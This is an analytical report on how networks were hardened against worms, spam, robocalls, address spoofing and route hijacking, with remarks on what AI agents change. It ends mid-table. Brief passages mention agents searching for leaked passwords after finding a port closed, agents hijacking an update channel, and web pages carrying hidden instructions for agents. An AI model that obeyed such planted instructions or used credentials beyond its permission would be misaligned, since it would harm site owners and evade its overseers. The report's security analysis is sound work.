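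On updated machines, some programs that relied on unsolicited incoming connections lost functions. *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Manion and McDowell, 2004), an alert for the US government's emergency response team, pointed users to Microsoft's list of these programs. The change was a minor inconvenience for most people, who could still reach any public address and make exceptions for programs they trusted.

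Automatic updates addressed the slow patching that had let all three worms spread. Windows XP already had the feature, so Microsoft had to persuade people to turn it on. Microsoft (2004) expected to deliver the service pack to about 100 million PCs this way in two months. Downloading patches manually had failed during Blaster, when so many people tried at once that they couldn't reach the update site for long periods. But automatic updating also lets one company change software on millions of machines, and an attacker who takes over an update channel can do the same, as the attack on Cline showed on a smaller scale.

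The best evidence that these measures worked comes from Microsoft's removal tool, which was still deleting between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster a day in 2005. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79% of the removals were on the original version of Windows XP, 21% were on Service Pack 1, and almost none were on Service Pack 2. The tool arrived with Microsoft's monthly updates, so up-to-date machines were probably well represented among those it checked, which makes their near absence from the removals stronger evidence.

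However, the figures can't show how much of this was due to the firewall, because Service Pack 2 also patched the flaw. Microsoft's Jason Garms credited the firewall with an immediate benefit against network attacks. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a firewall also keeps outsiders from reaching flaws that nobody has found, whereas a patch removes only a known one.

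As a side effect of address sharing, home routers gave the same protection to any computer behind them, whatever software it ran. They changed which computers strangers could reach but did not change the network between homes. Their contribution is hard to measure because, as Moore and colleagues noted, address sharing also hides how many machines behind a router are infected. Routers also gave no protection against a laptop that caught a worm at work and was then brought home.

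Internet providers also changed the network by filtering traffic. Some temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers during Code Red, and after Blaster many kept blocking the ports that Windows uses for file sharing and similar services. These filters work best on ports that strangers have little reason to use, and permanently blocking the web's port would have done more harm than most worms did.

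Filters may have kept later worms out of many homes, but the evidence is thin. Researchers watching for the Blaster worm saw no Blaster traffic from nearly 95% of the internet's networks. Filters could explain this, but many of those networks may also have had few vulnerable machines.

### Did attackers just change their minds?

Hardening may not be the only reason large worms became rarer after 2004. Most early worms earned their authors nothing, and *Cyberthreats* (2020), a retrospective by the security company Sophos, notes that the intent behind them was not always clear. As criminals learned to make money from spam, stolen bank details and rented botnets, they had good reason to avoid large outbreaks that would make the news and prompt people to look for a patch.

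Signs of this shift appeared early. Code Red II, released in August 2001, installed a back door through which anyone could run programs on the infected machine, instead of defacing websites as the original Code Red had. In 2003 other attackers used the flaw that Blaster exploited to install software for controlling computers remotely.

A period without worms is weak evidence for either explanation. eWeek's *From Melissa to Zotob* describes 2002 as free of worms, although none of the hardened software had reached customers by then. Slammer and Blaster followed within 20 months of the Gates memo.

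The removal figures are more helpful. Blaster kept scanning for machines to infect long after its author could have had any interest in it, so a change in criminals' methods can't explain why it infected old versions of Windows but not the new one. Hardening clearly protected the machines that received it. It is less clear that hardening caused the fall in the number of new worms. A change in criminals' methods could also explain the fall, but hardening may have partly caused that change. Once firewalls blocked uninvited connections, criminals had more reason to use email attachments and booby-trapped web pages, which people open themselves.

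Worms did not disappear. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from 2008. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack.

### Devices that nobody updates

The hardening of Windows did not protect cameras, video recorders and routers. In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over about 600,000 such devices at its peak by trying about 60 factory-default usernames and passwords. Many owners could not easily change the password, and many manufacturers had no way to send updates.

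Mirai's operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic. In September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with about 620 gigabits per second. A month later attackers using Mirai struck Dyn, a company that translated the names of many well-known sites into numeric addresses. Much of the United States had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and other sites for several hours. Those sites could do little to stop the attack, because the insecure devices belonged to other people.

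Botnets of this kind have kept growing. In late 2025 Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second from the Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet. The attack lasted 35 seconds and was then the largest on record, about fifty times larger than the one on Krebs. In January 2026 Krebs on Security reported that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes.

Kimwolf also got past home routers. Some households have a device or app that relays strangers' traffic through the home connection, often without the owner's knowledge, and companies rent out access to these relays. Kimwolf's operators used the relays to contact other devices in the same homes. The router would have blocked that contact from outside, but it came from a device already inside the home network. Governments have since begun to impose security requirements on device makers, but old devices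 can stay in use for many years.

### What may not hold for agents

The worm years are a precedent for keeping the network open by closing endpoints, but each time it took serious damage to get people to use defenses they already had. Patches for Code Red, Slammer and Blaster existed before the worms did, and Windows XP had a firewall for almost three years before Microsoft turned it on by default.

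Microsoft could distribute the remedy quickly because its software ran on most of the vulnerable machines. One change to a default setting could reach 100 million PCs. No company has that much control over today's mix of cameras, television boxes, cloud services and business software.

The worms also attacked in fixed ways. Slammer exploited one flaw through one port, so closing that port protected a machine from it. An agent that finds a port closed can look for a leaked password or a different flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Blocking the most common route of attack is still worthwhile, but it is no longer enough to stop an attacker.

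In 2003, experts could write an exploit in an afternoon, but defenders still had weeks to install a patch before a worm appeared, because few people had both the skill to write a worm and the desire to release one. Agents make that skill much easier to acquire.

Worms were also easy to notice. Slammer clogged networks within minutes, and Moore and colleagues observed that if it had spread for ten minutes and then gone dormant, many infected machines might never have been discovered. An agent that signs in with a stolen password need not cause any congestion.

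Finally, a firewall helps most on machines that don't need to accept connections from unknown computers. A public website has to accept them, as the US education department's did when agents looked for school statistics there. Even on a home computer, a firewall that blocks every unsolicited packet will let through a web page with hidden instructions for an agent, because the agent requested the page.

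## How have email and the telephone stayed open to strangers?

An email address or phone number loses much of its purpose if strangers can't reach it, whereas a home computer can refuse every uninvited connection and still be useful. Email and the telephone have long let strangers make contact almost for free, and both filled up with junk. Public websites now face the same problem with agents.

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) cites a filtering company's estimate that 65% of all email was spam by June 2004. Laurie and Clayton calculated that the average user was sent about 80 spam messages a day and 45 legitimate ones. Kaspersky, a security company, estimated that spam still made up 47% of email in 2024. People can still use email because most spam never reaches their inboxes.

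### Closing the easy routes

Early mail servers passed on messages from anyone to anyone, which helped when connections were unreliable. Spammers would give such a server, known as an open relay, one message and a list of thousands of recipients, and it would deliver the copies at its owner's expense. Administrators closed most of these relays from the late 1990s. New versions of mail software helped by refusing to relay for strangers unless someone turned relaying on. Much of the improvement came from this change of default, as it later did with the Windows firewall.

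Administrators also began to share lists of IP addresses that had sent spam. When a machine connects, the receiving server looks up its address in one or more of these blocklists and can refuse the message before reading it. One burst of spam could cut a machine off from thousands of mail servers. The lists were inexpensive and effective, but they gave a lot of power to the people who ran them. Someone who took over a spammer's old address had to ask them to remove it.

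Spammers moved on to sending mail through other people's machines. According to Laurie and Clayton, one blocklist held 2.6 million badly configured proxies (machines that relay traffic for others) on a typical day in June 2004. Viruses were also turning home computers into mail servers, and each hijacked machine at a large British provider sent an average of 21,000 emails a day. Many providers responded by blocking home customers' outgoing connections on port 25, which mail servers use to reach one another. Customers then had to send mail through the provider's own server, where the provider could count it. Most people never noticed, but anyone who wanted to run a mail server at home now needed the provider's consent.

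Content filters caught much of the spam that still got through. A common type estimates the probability that a message is spam from how often its words have appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. In a 2003 test, the best commercial products cut spam to about 6% of the volume of legitimate mail. For the average user in 2004, that would have meant fewer than three spam messages a day instead of 80. Filters don't block senders just for being strangers, but their mistakes are hard to notice because the sender often isn't told that a message went to the spam folder, and the recipient has no reason to look there.

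### One message, three checks

None of these defences established who had sent a message. Suppose a dentist's office with the domain name dentist.example emails an appointment reminder to a patient who uses Gmail. The message carries two sender addresses. The office's server gives one at the start of the exchange, as a return address for error reports. The other is in the From line, and it is the only one the patient sees. Email's original rules let a sender write anything in either place, so a scammer could put the dentist's domain in both. Sending traffic, mail or calls under a false address, name or number is called spoofing.

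SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivers the message. The office publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail and puts it in the domain name system, the public directory that turns names into addresses. Gmail's server takes the domain from the return address, fetches the list, and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. Legitimate mail can fail the check. A reminder forwarded from the patient's old university account, for example, arrives from the university's machine, which isn't on the dentist's list.

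DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message itself, so it usually still works after forwarding. The office's server computes a hash, a short number derived from the text and the main headers, and signs it with a private key. It attaches the signature and the name dentist.example. Gmail's server fetches the matching public key from the directory and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the office's key signed the message, and nobody has since changed the signed parts.

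A scammer can pass both checks and still appear to write from the dentist's office. The scammer registers scam.example, publishes an SPF list and a DKIM key for it, and uses it in the return address and the signature, but writes dentist.example in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the From line to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM, so this message fails. The office also asks receivers, in a published policy, to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

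The scammer can still register dentist-reminders.example and pass all three checks, because the checks establish only which domain a message came from. They mainly help by letting a filter build up a history for each domain that strangers can't easily use as their own.

### The mailbox companies' rules

For years these checks were optional. Google's *Email sender guidelines* now require every sender to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use both along with DMARC. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the bulk rules took effect in February 2024 for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Since November 2025, Gmail has been rejecting more mail that breaks the rules.

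Google also wants senders to keep their spam rate, the share of messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.1%. Both Google and Yahoo set an upper limit of 0.3%, and Yahoo shares Google's 5,000-message threshold, according to OneSignal's *New Google and Yahoo email updates*, a guide for customers of a marketing service. A sender that crosses the message threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Microsoft announced similar requirements in April 2025 and began rejecting mail under them on 5 May, according to *Best Practices*, a vendor's guide.

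Three companies, not a parliament or standards body, imposed these rules, and senders complied because so many of the people they wanted to reach had mailboxes with those companies. The rules are fairly mild. Setting up the records costs little, and senders can comply with a DMARC policy set to request no action from receivers.

Most small independent mail servers fall below the bulk threshold, yet their owners complain that they struggle to get mail delivered. One reason is that a new server has no history. An old column on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, cites an estimate that a machine sending mail for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. If that is right, a filter that rejected all new servers would mostly block spam, but it would also block every honest newcomer.

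Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer, gave up running his own mail server in 2022, after 23 years. He complained that large providers blocked whole ranges of addresses because of what other machines in those ranges had done. That is one person's experience, and some people still run small servers without much trouble. There seems to be no good public count of the legitimate mail that such servers lose. But his complaint is believable because providers have an incentive to block too much. Their users complain about spam they receive and rarely about a stranger's message they never saw.

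### The price of a stamp

If spam is profitable because sending email is free, an obvious remedy is to charge senders. In slides for a talk on their paper, Laurie and Clayton calculated that a charge of one cent per email would cost senders $91 billion a year. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time instead of money.

Hashcash, the best-known version, works like a stamp. The sender's computer builds a line of text from the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and computes its hash. It keeps changing the number until the hash, written in binary, starts with a required number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer. Including the address and time stops the sender from reusing the stamp for another recipient or saving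 it for later.

By Laurie and Clayton's estimates, a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would have been enough to make spamming unprofitable at the price spammers charged. They estimated that a spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to own and run, and added another $1 for the spammer's wages. Spammers charged advertisers around 0.005 cents a message, so each machine had to send 40,000 messages a day to bring in $2. With a 2.2-second puzzle, it could send only about 39,000.

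But spammers could raise their prices. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents a message and could probably afford it again. About three spam messages in 100,000 led to a sale, so at that price each sale would cost $33 in advertising, less than the $50 that a mortgage lead alone was worth. A spammer charging 0.1 cents would need to send only 2,000 messages a day from each machine, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

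Spammers could also steal computing time instead of paying for it. The third row of the table assumes that they control a million hijacked machines and that the aim is to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail.

| Assumption | Daily limit per machine | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Own machines, 0.005 cents a message | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| Own machines, 0.1 cents a message | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
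| A million hijacked machines | 250 | 346 seconds |

A limit of 2,000 messages a day would be far above the roughly 60 legitimate messages that an average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even with puzzles designed to reduce that advantage, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest. Holding fast machines to 2,000 messages would therefore limit an ordinary machine to about 500, roughly eight times the average. Accounting for hijacked machines lowers the limit to about four times the average.

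Many honest senders exceed the average by more than that, at least for short periods. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's logs for about 50,000 customers of the British provider. Many people turn on a computer, send several messages and turn it off again, so the hourly figures matter most. The puzzles would have hindered 13% of customers under the stricter limit and 5% under the looser one. Puzzles hard enough to stop the spammers would also have stopped a significant number of honest senders.

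Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, replied that he wasn't requiring it of everyone. He used it to rescue legitimate messages that a filter might discard. Others suggested requiring proof of work only for a first contact. Laurie answered in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such variations might change the calculations but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen later proposed in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that only mail that looks like spam should require proof of work. These schemes ease the burden on legitimate senders, but they need a filter or a list of known senders to decide who must do the computation, and that filter or list does most of the spam blocking.

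If an agent does the spammer's job for almost nothing, the $1 for wages disappears, and the 43-second puzzle has to take 86 seconds. More convincing messages would require a much longer puzzle. As an invented example, if an agent tailored each message to its recipient and raised sales from three in 100,000 to three in 1,000, each message would be worth 15 cents to the advertiser at $50 profit per sale. Fifteen cents bought 3.6 hours of computing at Laurie and Clayton's prices, so a puzzle would have to take about that long to remove the profit. Running the agent would use up part of the 15 cents, but probably not most of it for long.

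Honest people will use agents too, and those agents will presumably send more mail than their owners did. Any price per message low enough for these users to afford will also let spammers send more.

### Whistles and false numbers

The telephone network had a security problem decades before robocalls. American long-distance exchanges used to control calls with tones sent over the same channel as the voices. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz meant a line was idle. A caller could dial a free number and play that tone into the handset, and the distant exchange would react as if the caller had hung up. The caller then played the tones for a different number. The billing equipment still recorded a free call, so the second call cost nothing. Hobbyists built devices called blue boxes to play these tones.

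From the 1970s, phone companies moved the control signals to a separate data network that callers could not reach with sounds. This ended the fraud without requiring anyone to prove their identity or stopping anyone from calling anyone else. (Prompt injection exploits a similar mixture of commands and content, but nobody has found an equally clean way to separate them inside a language model.)

The new network kept callers away from the controls but still depended on phone companies to be honest. The company where a call starts supplies the caller's number, and the other companies used to pass it on without checking it. That was tolerable while there were few companies. Internet calling made it cheap to start a phone company, and by April 2026 nearly 11,000 voice providers had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator. Some let their customers display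 any number they like, so a scammer can show a bank's number or one from the victim's own town.

### Signed calls

The American remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller numbers. ConsumerAffairs' *Most phone companies haven't done enough to stop robocalls, report says* dates the requirement to 2021 for the largest companies and 2023 for smaller ones. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how a signed call works:

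1. The caller's phone company creates a small record with the calling number, the company's name and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
2. The company signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Any companies in between pass the record along.
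4. The recipient's phone company fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It can then use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

A company needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body sets the conditions for getting and losing one.

The signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so it is lost if a call crosses an older circuit. TNS (2025), a company that analyses call traffic, found that 84% of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in the first half of 2025. Across the hundreds of phone companies that TransNexus serves, however, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That was the highest share TransNexus had ever recorded.

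Even the top grade, an A, is a poor guide to a caller's intentions. In the same data, robocalls (automated calls) made up 3.2% of all calls and 1.6% of those with an A. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. One firm told the FCC that phone companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity," yet the rules rely on these companies to judge their own paying customers.

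American robocall figures show at best a modest improvement. They come mainly from YouMail, a call-blocking company, and include wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders. Robocalls fell from 58.5 billion in 2019 to 52.5 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 48.7 billion in the year to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total in almost four years.

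The number of unwanted calls is a better measure. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group PIRG, found that scam and telemarketing calls rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the level in 2019, before Congress passed the law that required signing. The increase seems to have been temporary, since the figure for July 2026 was 2.13 billion. But the average loss among people who lost money to a scam call rose from $3,690 in the first half of 2025 to $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

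It is unclear whether signing has failed, because nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it and many companies have yet to adopt it fully. PIRG counted 47% of phone companies as fully compliant in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 42% in October 2026. Murray and colleagues suggest that a new $10,000 penalty for false filings may have made companies more honest, which would explain part of the fall.

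Signatures also help investigators trace calls to the company that let them onto the phone network. Relatively few companies may be responsible for most illegal calls. In one analysis submitted to the FCC, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of them. In August 2025 the FCC barred other phone companies from accepting calls from nearly 1,400 providers because of deficient filings, not proven scams. On 19 November 2026 it voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to American phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?*.

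The FCC also wants phone companies to collect a name, an address and a government ID number from every new or renewing customer. Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026) reports objections that this would endanger whistleblowers and people fleeing abusive partners, who may need a phone that nobody can trace to them. If a few dozen carriers do account for most illegal calls, the FCC should act against those carriers before it takes anonymity away from everyone.

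### Who still gets through?

In *An end to fully open networks*, the marketing writer Seth Godin (2026) argues that this kind of openness is ending. He says friction used to make contact from strangers bearable, because stamps cost money and a phone call needed a person to dial. Spam is free to send but still burdens the recipient. He thinks AI, cloud computing and internet calling will multiply the problem until "open networks can't survive". He proposes a cost for senders and an identity layer that keeps scammers from being fully anonymous. Either an open protocol or a single monopolist might provide both.

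Godin's history understates how viable early spam was by treating most of it as uneconomic. One spammer reportedly sent 50 to 250 million messages a day in 2004 at 0.02 cents each, or $10,000 to $50,000 a day, and email survived. Sending was already so cheap that AI can hardly make it much cheaper, so the new danger is messages that persuade more people and get past more filters. Laurie and Clayton's calculations also count against Godin's proposed charge. DMARC already gives email a form of identity layer.

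His argument about the telephone is stronger. A phone conversation used to require a person at the other end, but an agent can now hold one. He also points out that networks can die because people stop listening. He says spam ended Usenet, an early system of public discussion groups, because nobody had a reason to remove it and people stopped coming. Something similar is happening to phone calls. The radio station WJR advises its listeners not to answer unknown callers at all, which is sensible, but means they would also miss a hospital calling from an unfamiliar number.

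Email fits the idea that a network can stay formally open while reputation and a few large filters determine who is heard. Anyone may still set up a mail server without a licence, but in practice Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decide whether much of its mail gets read. The telephone fits less well. Ordinary people can still call any number, but a regulator decides which companies may connect them, and the final filter is often a person who doesn't answer. This harms a stranger with one important call to make more than it harms scammers, who can succeed even when most of their calls are ignored.

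Agents are likely to make reputation matter more on both networks. Filters catch a lot of junk because it is repetitive or badly written, but an agent can make every message different and plausible. When the message itself gives fewer signs of junk, a filter has to rely more on the sender's history, which an honest newcomer doesn't have.

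## Why do some internet-wide fixes spread and others stall?

Gmail could make companies authenticate their email because it could refuse messages from those that didn't. Nobody has that kind of power over most of the internet's shared infrastructure. Tens of thousands of separately run networks carry one another's traffic, and a fix to how they do it works only if many of them adopt it.

How far an internet-wide fix spreads depends in large part on who pays for it and who benefits. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, grew from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them in about five years. DNSSEC, which signs the answers to name lookups, covers about 7% of domain names after three decades of work. Two other fixes, one against false source addresses and one against false claims to blocks of addresses, fall somewhere in between.

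### False source addresses

Since routers usually don't check a packet's source address, an attacker can make innocent servers flood a victim. To attack a hospital's website, for example, the attacker sends short queries to thousands of public name servers and gives the hospital's address as the source, so the servers send their replies to the hospital. If each reply is 50 times as long as the query, an attacker who can send one gigabit per second can hit the hospital with 50. The hospital sees only traffic from legitimate servers, and nothing in that traffic identifies the attacker.

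Spoofing can also harm the owner of the forged address. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues report in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that in April 2019 an attacker ran suspicious scans that appeared to come from large American banks. The addresses ended up on blocklists, and people whose security software used those lists could no longer reach their banks.

The remedy is source address validation, which engineers have recommended since 2000 in a document known as BCP 38. An internet provider knows which addresses its customers have, so its routers can drop any outgoing packet whose source address isn't one of them. This would end attacks that send requests to name servers from forged addresses, but it wouldn't stop a botnet that floods its victim from the devices' real addresses.

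Outsiders can't see whether a network filters out packets with false addresses, so someone has to test it from inside. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, gives volunteers a program that tries to send such packets to the group's own servers. Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let them out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. The share was similar in November 2026, when CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* showed that 202 of the 777 networks tested over IPv4 in the past year, or 26%, were at least partly open to spoofing. These figures exclude tests from behind a device that shares addresses. The true share may be higher, because a network whose staff have never heard of the problem is less likely to have a volunteer on it.

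Persuasion has had little effect. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, and when they stopped, the rate of repairs didn't drop. They also found that joining a public initiative for safer routing made little visible difference, though most members had pledged to filter. In the tests most likely to come from ordinary visitors, 25% of the initiative's networks allowed spoofing, compared with 22% of networks in general. A US science agency encouraged applicants for certain grants to deal with spoofing, also without visible effect.

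CAIDA also names offenders every month on a mailing list for network operators. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) lists an American network, ACS-INTERNET, that first failed the test in September 2016 and was still failing nine years later. The *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed, so the publicity may have helped, though slowly.

### Who may announce an address

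Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and use these announcements to decide where to send packets. The protocol they use, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), has no built-in way to check whether a network has the right to the addresses it announces. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, other networks accepted it, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

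RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets networks check such claims:

1. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce it. The statement also limits how finely that network may divide the block.
2. Other networks download these statements and verify the signatures, which they can trace back to the registries that hand out addresses.
3. Their routers compare each announcement with the statements. An announcement from the wrong network, or for too small a piece of the block, is invalid.
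4. Routers that filter drop invalid announcements. They still accept announcements for addresses that no statement covers, since otherwise a large part of the internet would disappear.

Signing has spread well. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, used data from a monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency, to report that signed statements covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share of valid routes at 60.3% by February 2026. Chinese networks then signed in large numbers, which Kentik, a network-monitoring company, says raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%. The most recent global figure is 67%, from *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, a post on the blog of Ipregistry, a vendor.

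Filtering lags far behind signing. APNIC found filtering at only 26.6% of its measurement points, ranging from 61.3% in the North American registry's region to 13.2% in APNIC's own. Operators sign first because signing carries little risk and protects their own addresses. Filtering can make them lose traffic, because some invalid announcements are honest mistakes. If a shop's provider writes the wrong network number in its signed statement, every network that filters will be unable to reach the shop, and those networks' customers will complain to them.

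Large carriers have done a lot to overcome this. AT&T began dropping invalid routes from its peers in February 2019, and NTT, another of the biggest carriers, did so in 2020. When a carrier of that size filters, false routes don't reach smaller networks through it, even if those networks have done nothing. Filtering also puts pressure on anyone with a mistaken statement to fix it, because they lose contact with the carrier's customers until they do. APNIC notes that a country's measured rate can climb quickly once a few major carriers start filtering. According to Noction's *RPKI invalid routes*, most large carriers and cloud companies now filter. Noction sells routing software, so this is weak evidence, but if it is true, false routes no longer travel as far as one would expect from the 26.6%.

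RPKI checks only which network a route ends at, so an attacker can still pass the check by claiming to be a neighbour of the rightful network. A newer kind of signed statement, in which a network lists its providers, should make this harder. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that about 0.5% of networks had published one.

### Signed answers to name lookups

To find the address for a bank's domain name, a browser usually asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and stores the answers for reuse. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false answer among a resolver's stored answers. Everyone who then asked that resolver for the bank's address would get the attacker's instead, with no way to tell it was false.

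With DNSSEC, the bank signs its records. The operator of .com publishes a signed fingerprint of the bank's key, and the root of the name system does the same for .com's key. A resolver that has the root's key can check this chain from the root down and reject an answer whose signature is invalid.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed its records and the resolver checks the signatures. Engineers published the first full specification in 1997 and a stable one in 2005. By 2023, 92% of top-level domains such as .com were signed, but only 4.3% of the names under .com were, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts checking at 36% and signing at 7% in 2025. People in the industry often quote the 36%, but CircleID points out that it mostly reflects which resolvers internet providers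 use. The 7% better reflects what domain owners have chosen to do.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature, and few lookups meet both conditions. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Geoff Huston estimated that DNSSEC protected roughly 1% of lookups, since about a third of users had a resolver that checked and 3.2% of lookups were for signed names. This assumes that people with checking resolvers visit signed sites as often as anyone else, which is probably close enough. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had not signed their most heavily used names.

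Owners of domain names have reasons to hesitate before signing them. If the bank makes an error when it changes its keys, its domain stops working for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, while customers of a bank that never signed notice nothing. In CircleID's *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC*, Roy Arends of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, recalls telling operators of top-level domains to sign because nobody below them could do so otherwise, and because internet providers would never start checking if nothing was signed. His co-author adds that promoters pushed DNSSEC on organisations that weren't ready, most notoriously the US government's .gov domain in 2008 and 2009. The resulting outages gave DNSSEC a bad reputation that persists despite later improvements.

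Setting it up also often means copying keys between companies by hand. Several national domains, including those of Switzerland and Sweden, have automated this successfully. But .com, which has 42% of the world's domain names, needs ICANN's approval to do the same.

### Encrypted websites

An unencrypted web page is readable on every network it crosses between the server and the visitor. Anyone who controls one of those networks, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can read the page or replace it with a malicious one.

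HTTPS prevents this with certificates. An operator proves to a certificate authority that it controls the site's domain name, for example by publishing a code the authority chose. The authority then signs a certificate that ties the name to the site's public key. When a browser connects, the server presents the certificate and shows that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the authority's signature against a list of authorities it trusts, and the two sides encrypt everything that follows.

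In 2015, between 30% and 45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. The share passed half on desktop computers in 2016 (Google, 2016) and reached 95% to 99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). It has barely moved since. Most of the remaining page loads without HTTPS are from private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Operators can't easily get certificates for these addresses because millions of routers use the same one. On public sites alone, the share in 2025 was about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Macs.

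HTTPS spread partly because certificates, which used to cost money and take some effort to install, became free and automatic. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering them to the public that way in December 2015. Threatpost's *Half of Chrome Pageloads Are HTTPS* credited free certificates with part of the early rise. A year later, Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* called Let's Encrypt a major driver. By then, 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37. Google was one of Let's Encrypt's sponsors.

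Browser makers then discouraged sites from going without HTTPS. Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and tried HTTPS first for addresses typed into its address bar from 2021, as Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) recounts. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an unencrypted connection to a public site, unless they turn the setting off. Google could do this because so few unencrypted sites were left. In its trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

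Google had also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of them the change wasn't especially hard but had never received attention. Lack of attention seems to be a common reason that fixes stall, and showing a warning to every visitor is a good way to overcome it.

### Who pays and who gains

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks had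 much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

Anderson also discussed the economist Hal Varian's point that someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop that computer being used to attack Amazon. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on third parties an externality. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner doesn't pay for the harm its smoke does to others.

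Filtering false addresses is a severe case of this problem. A network that filters pays for the work, while strangers on other networks get nearly all the benefit. Its own customers remain as exposed as before, because attackers can send packets with false addresses from networks that don't filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that filtering costs a provider $20,000 a year, saves it $2,000 in bandwidth and spares other people $200,000 in damage. The world would be $182,000 better off, but the provider would lose $18,000, so it has no commercial reason to filter.

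A contributor to CircleID (2014) disputed this comparison with an overused commons, arguing in part that bandwidth isn't free, so operators have their own reasons to filter. Filtering does save bandwidth, but only a little. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which most operators said that spoofed packets made up only a small fraction of their traffic.

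Four questions bring out the differences between the repairs:

| Repair | Who pays? | Who gains? | Does partial adoption help? | Who could compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address validation | The network that filters | Mostly strangers | Only a little, since attackers can use the networks that don't filter | Governments or equipment makers, but none has done so widely |
| RPKI | Address holders, a little; networks that filter, more | Address holders, and the customers of networks that filter | Yes, especially when large carriers filter | Large carriers, to some extent |
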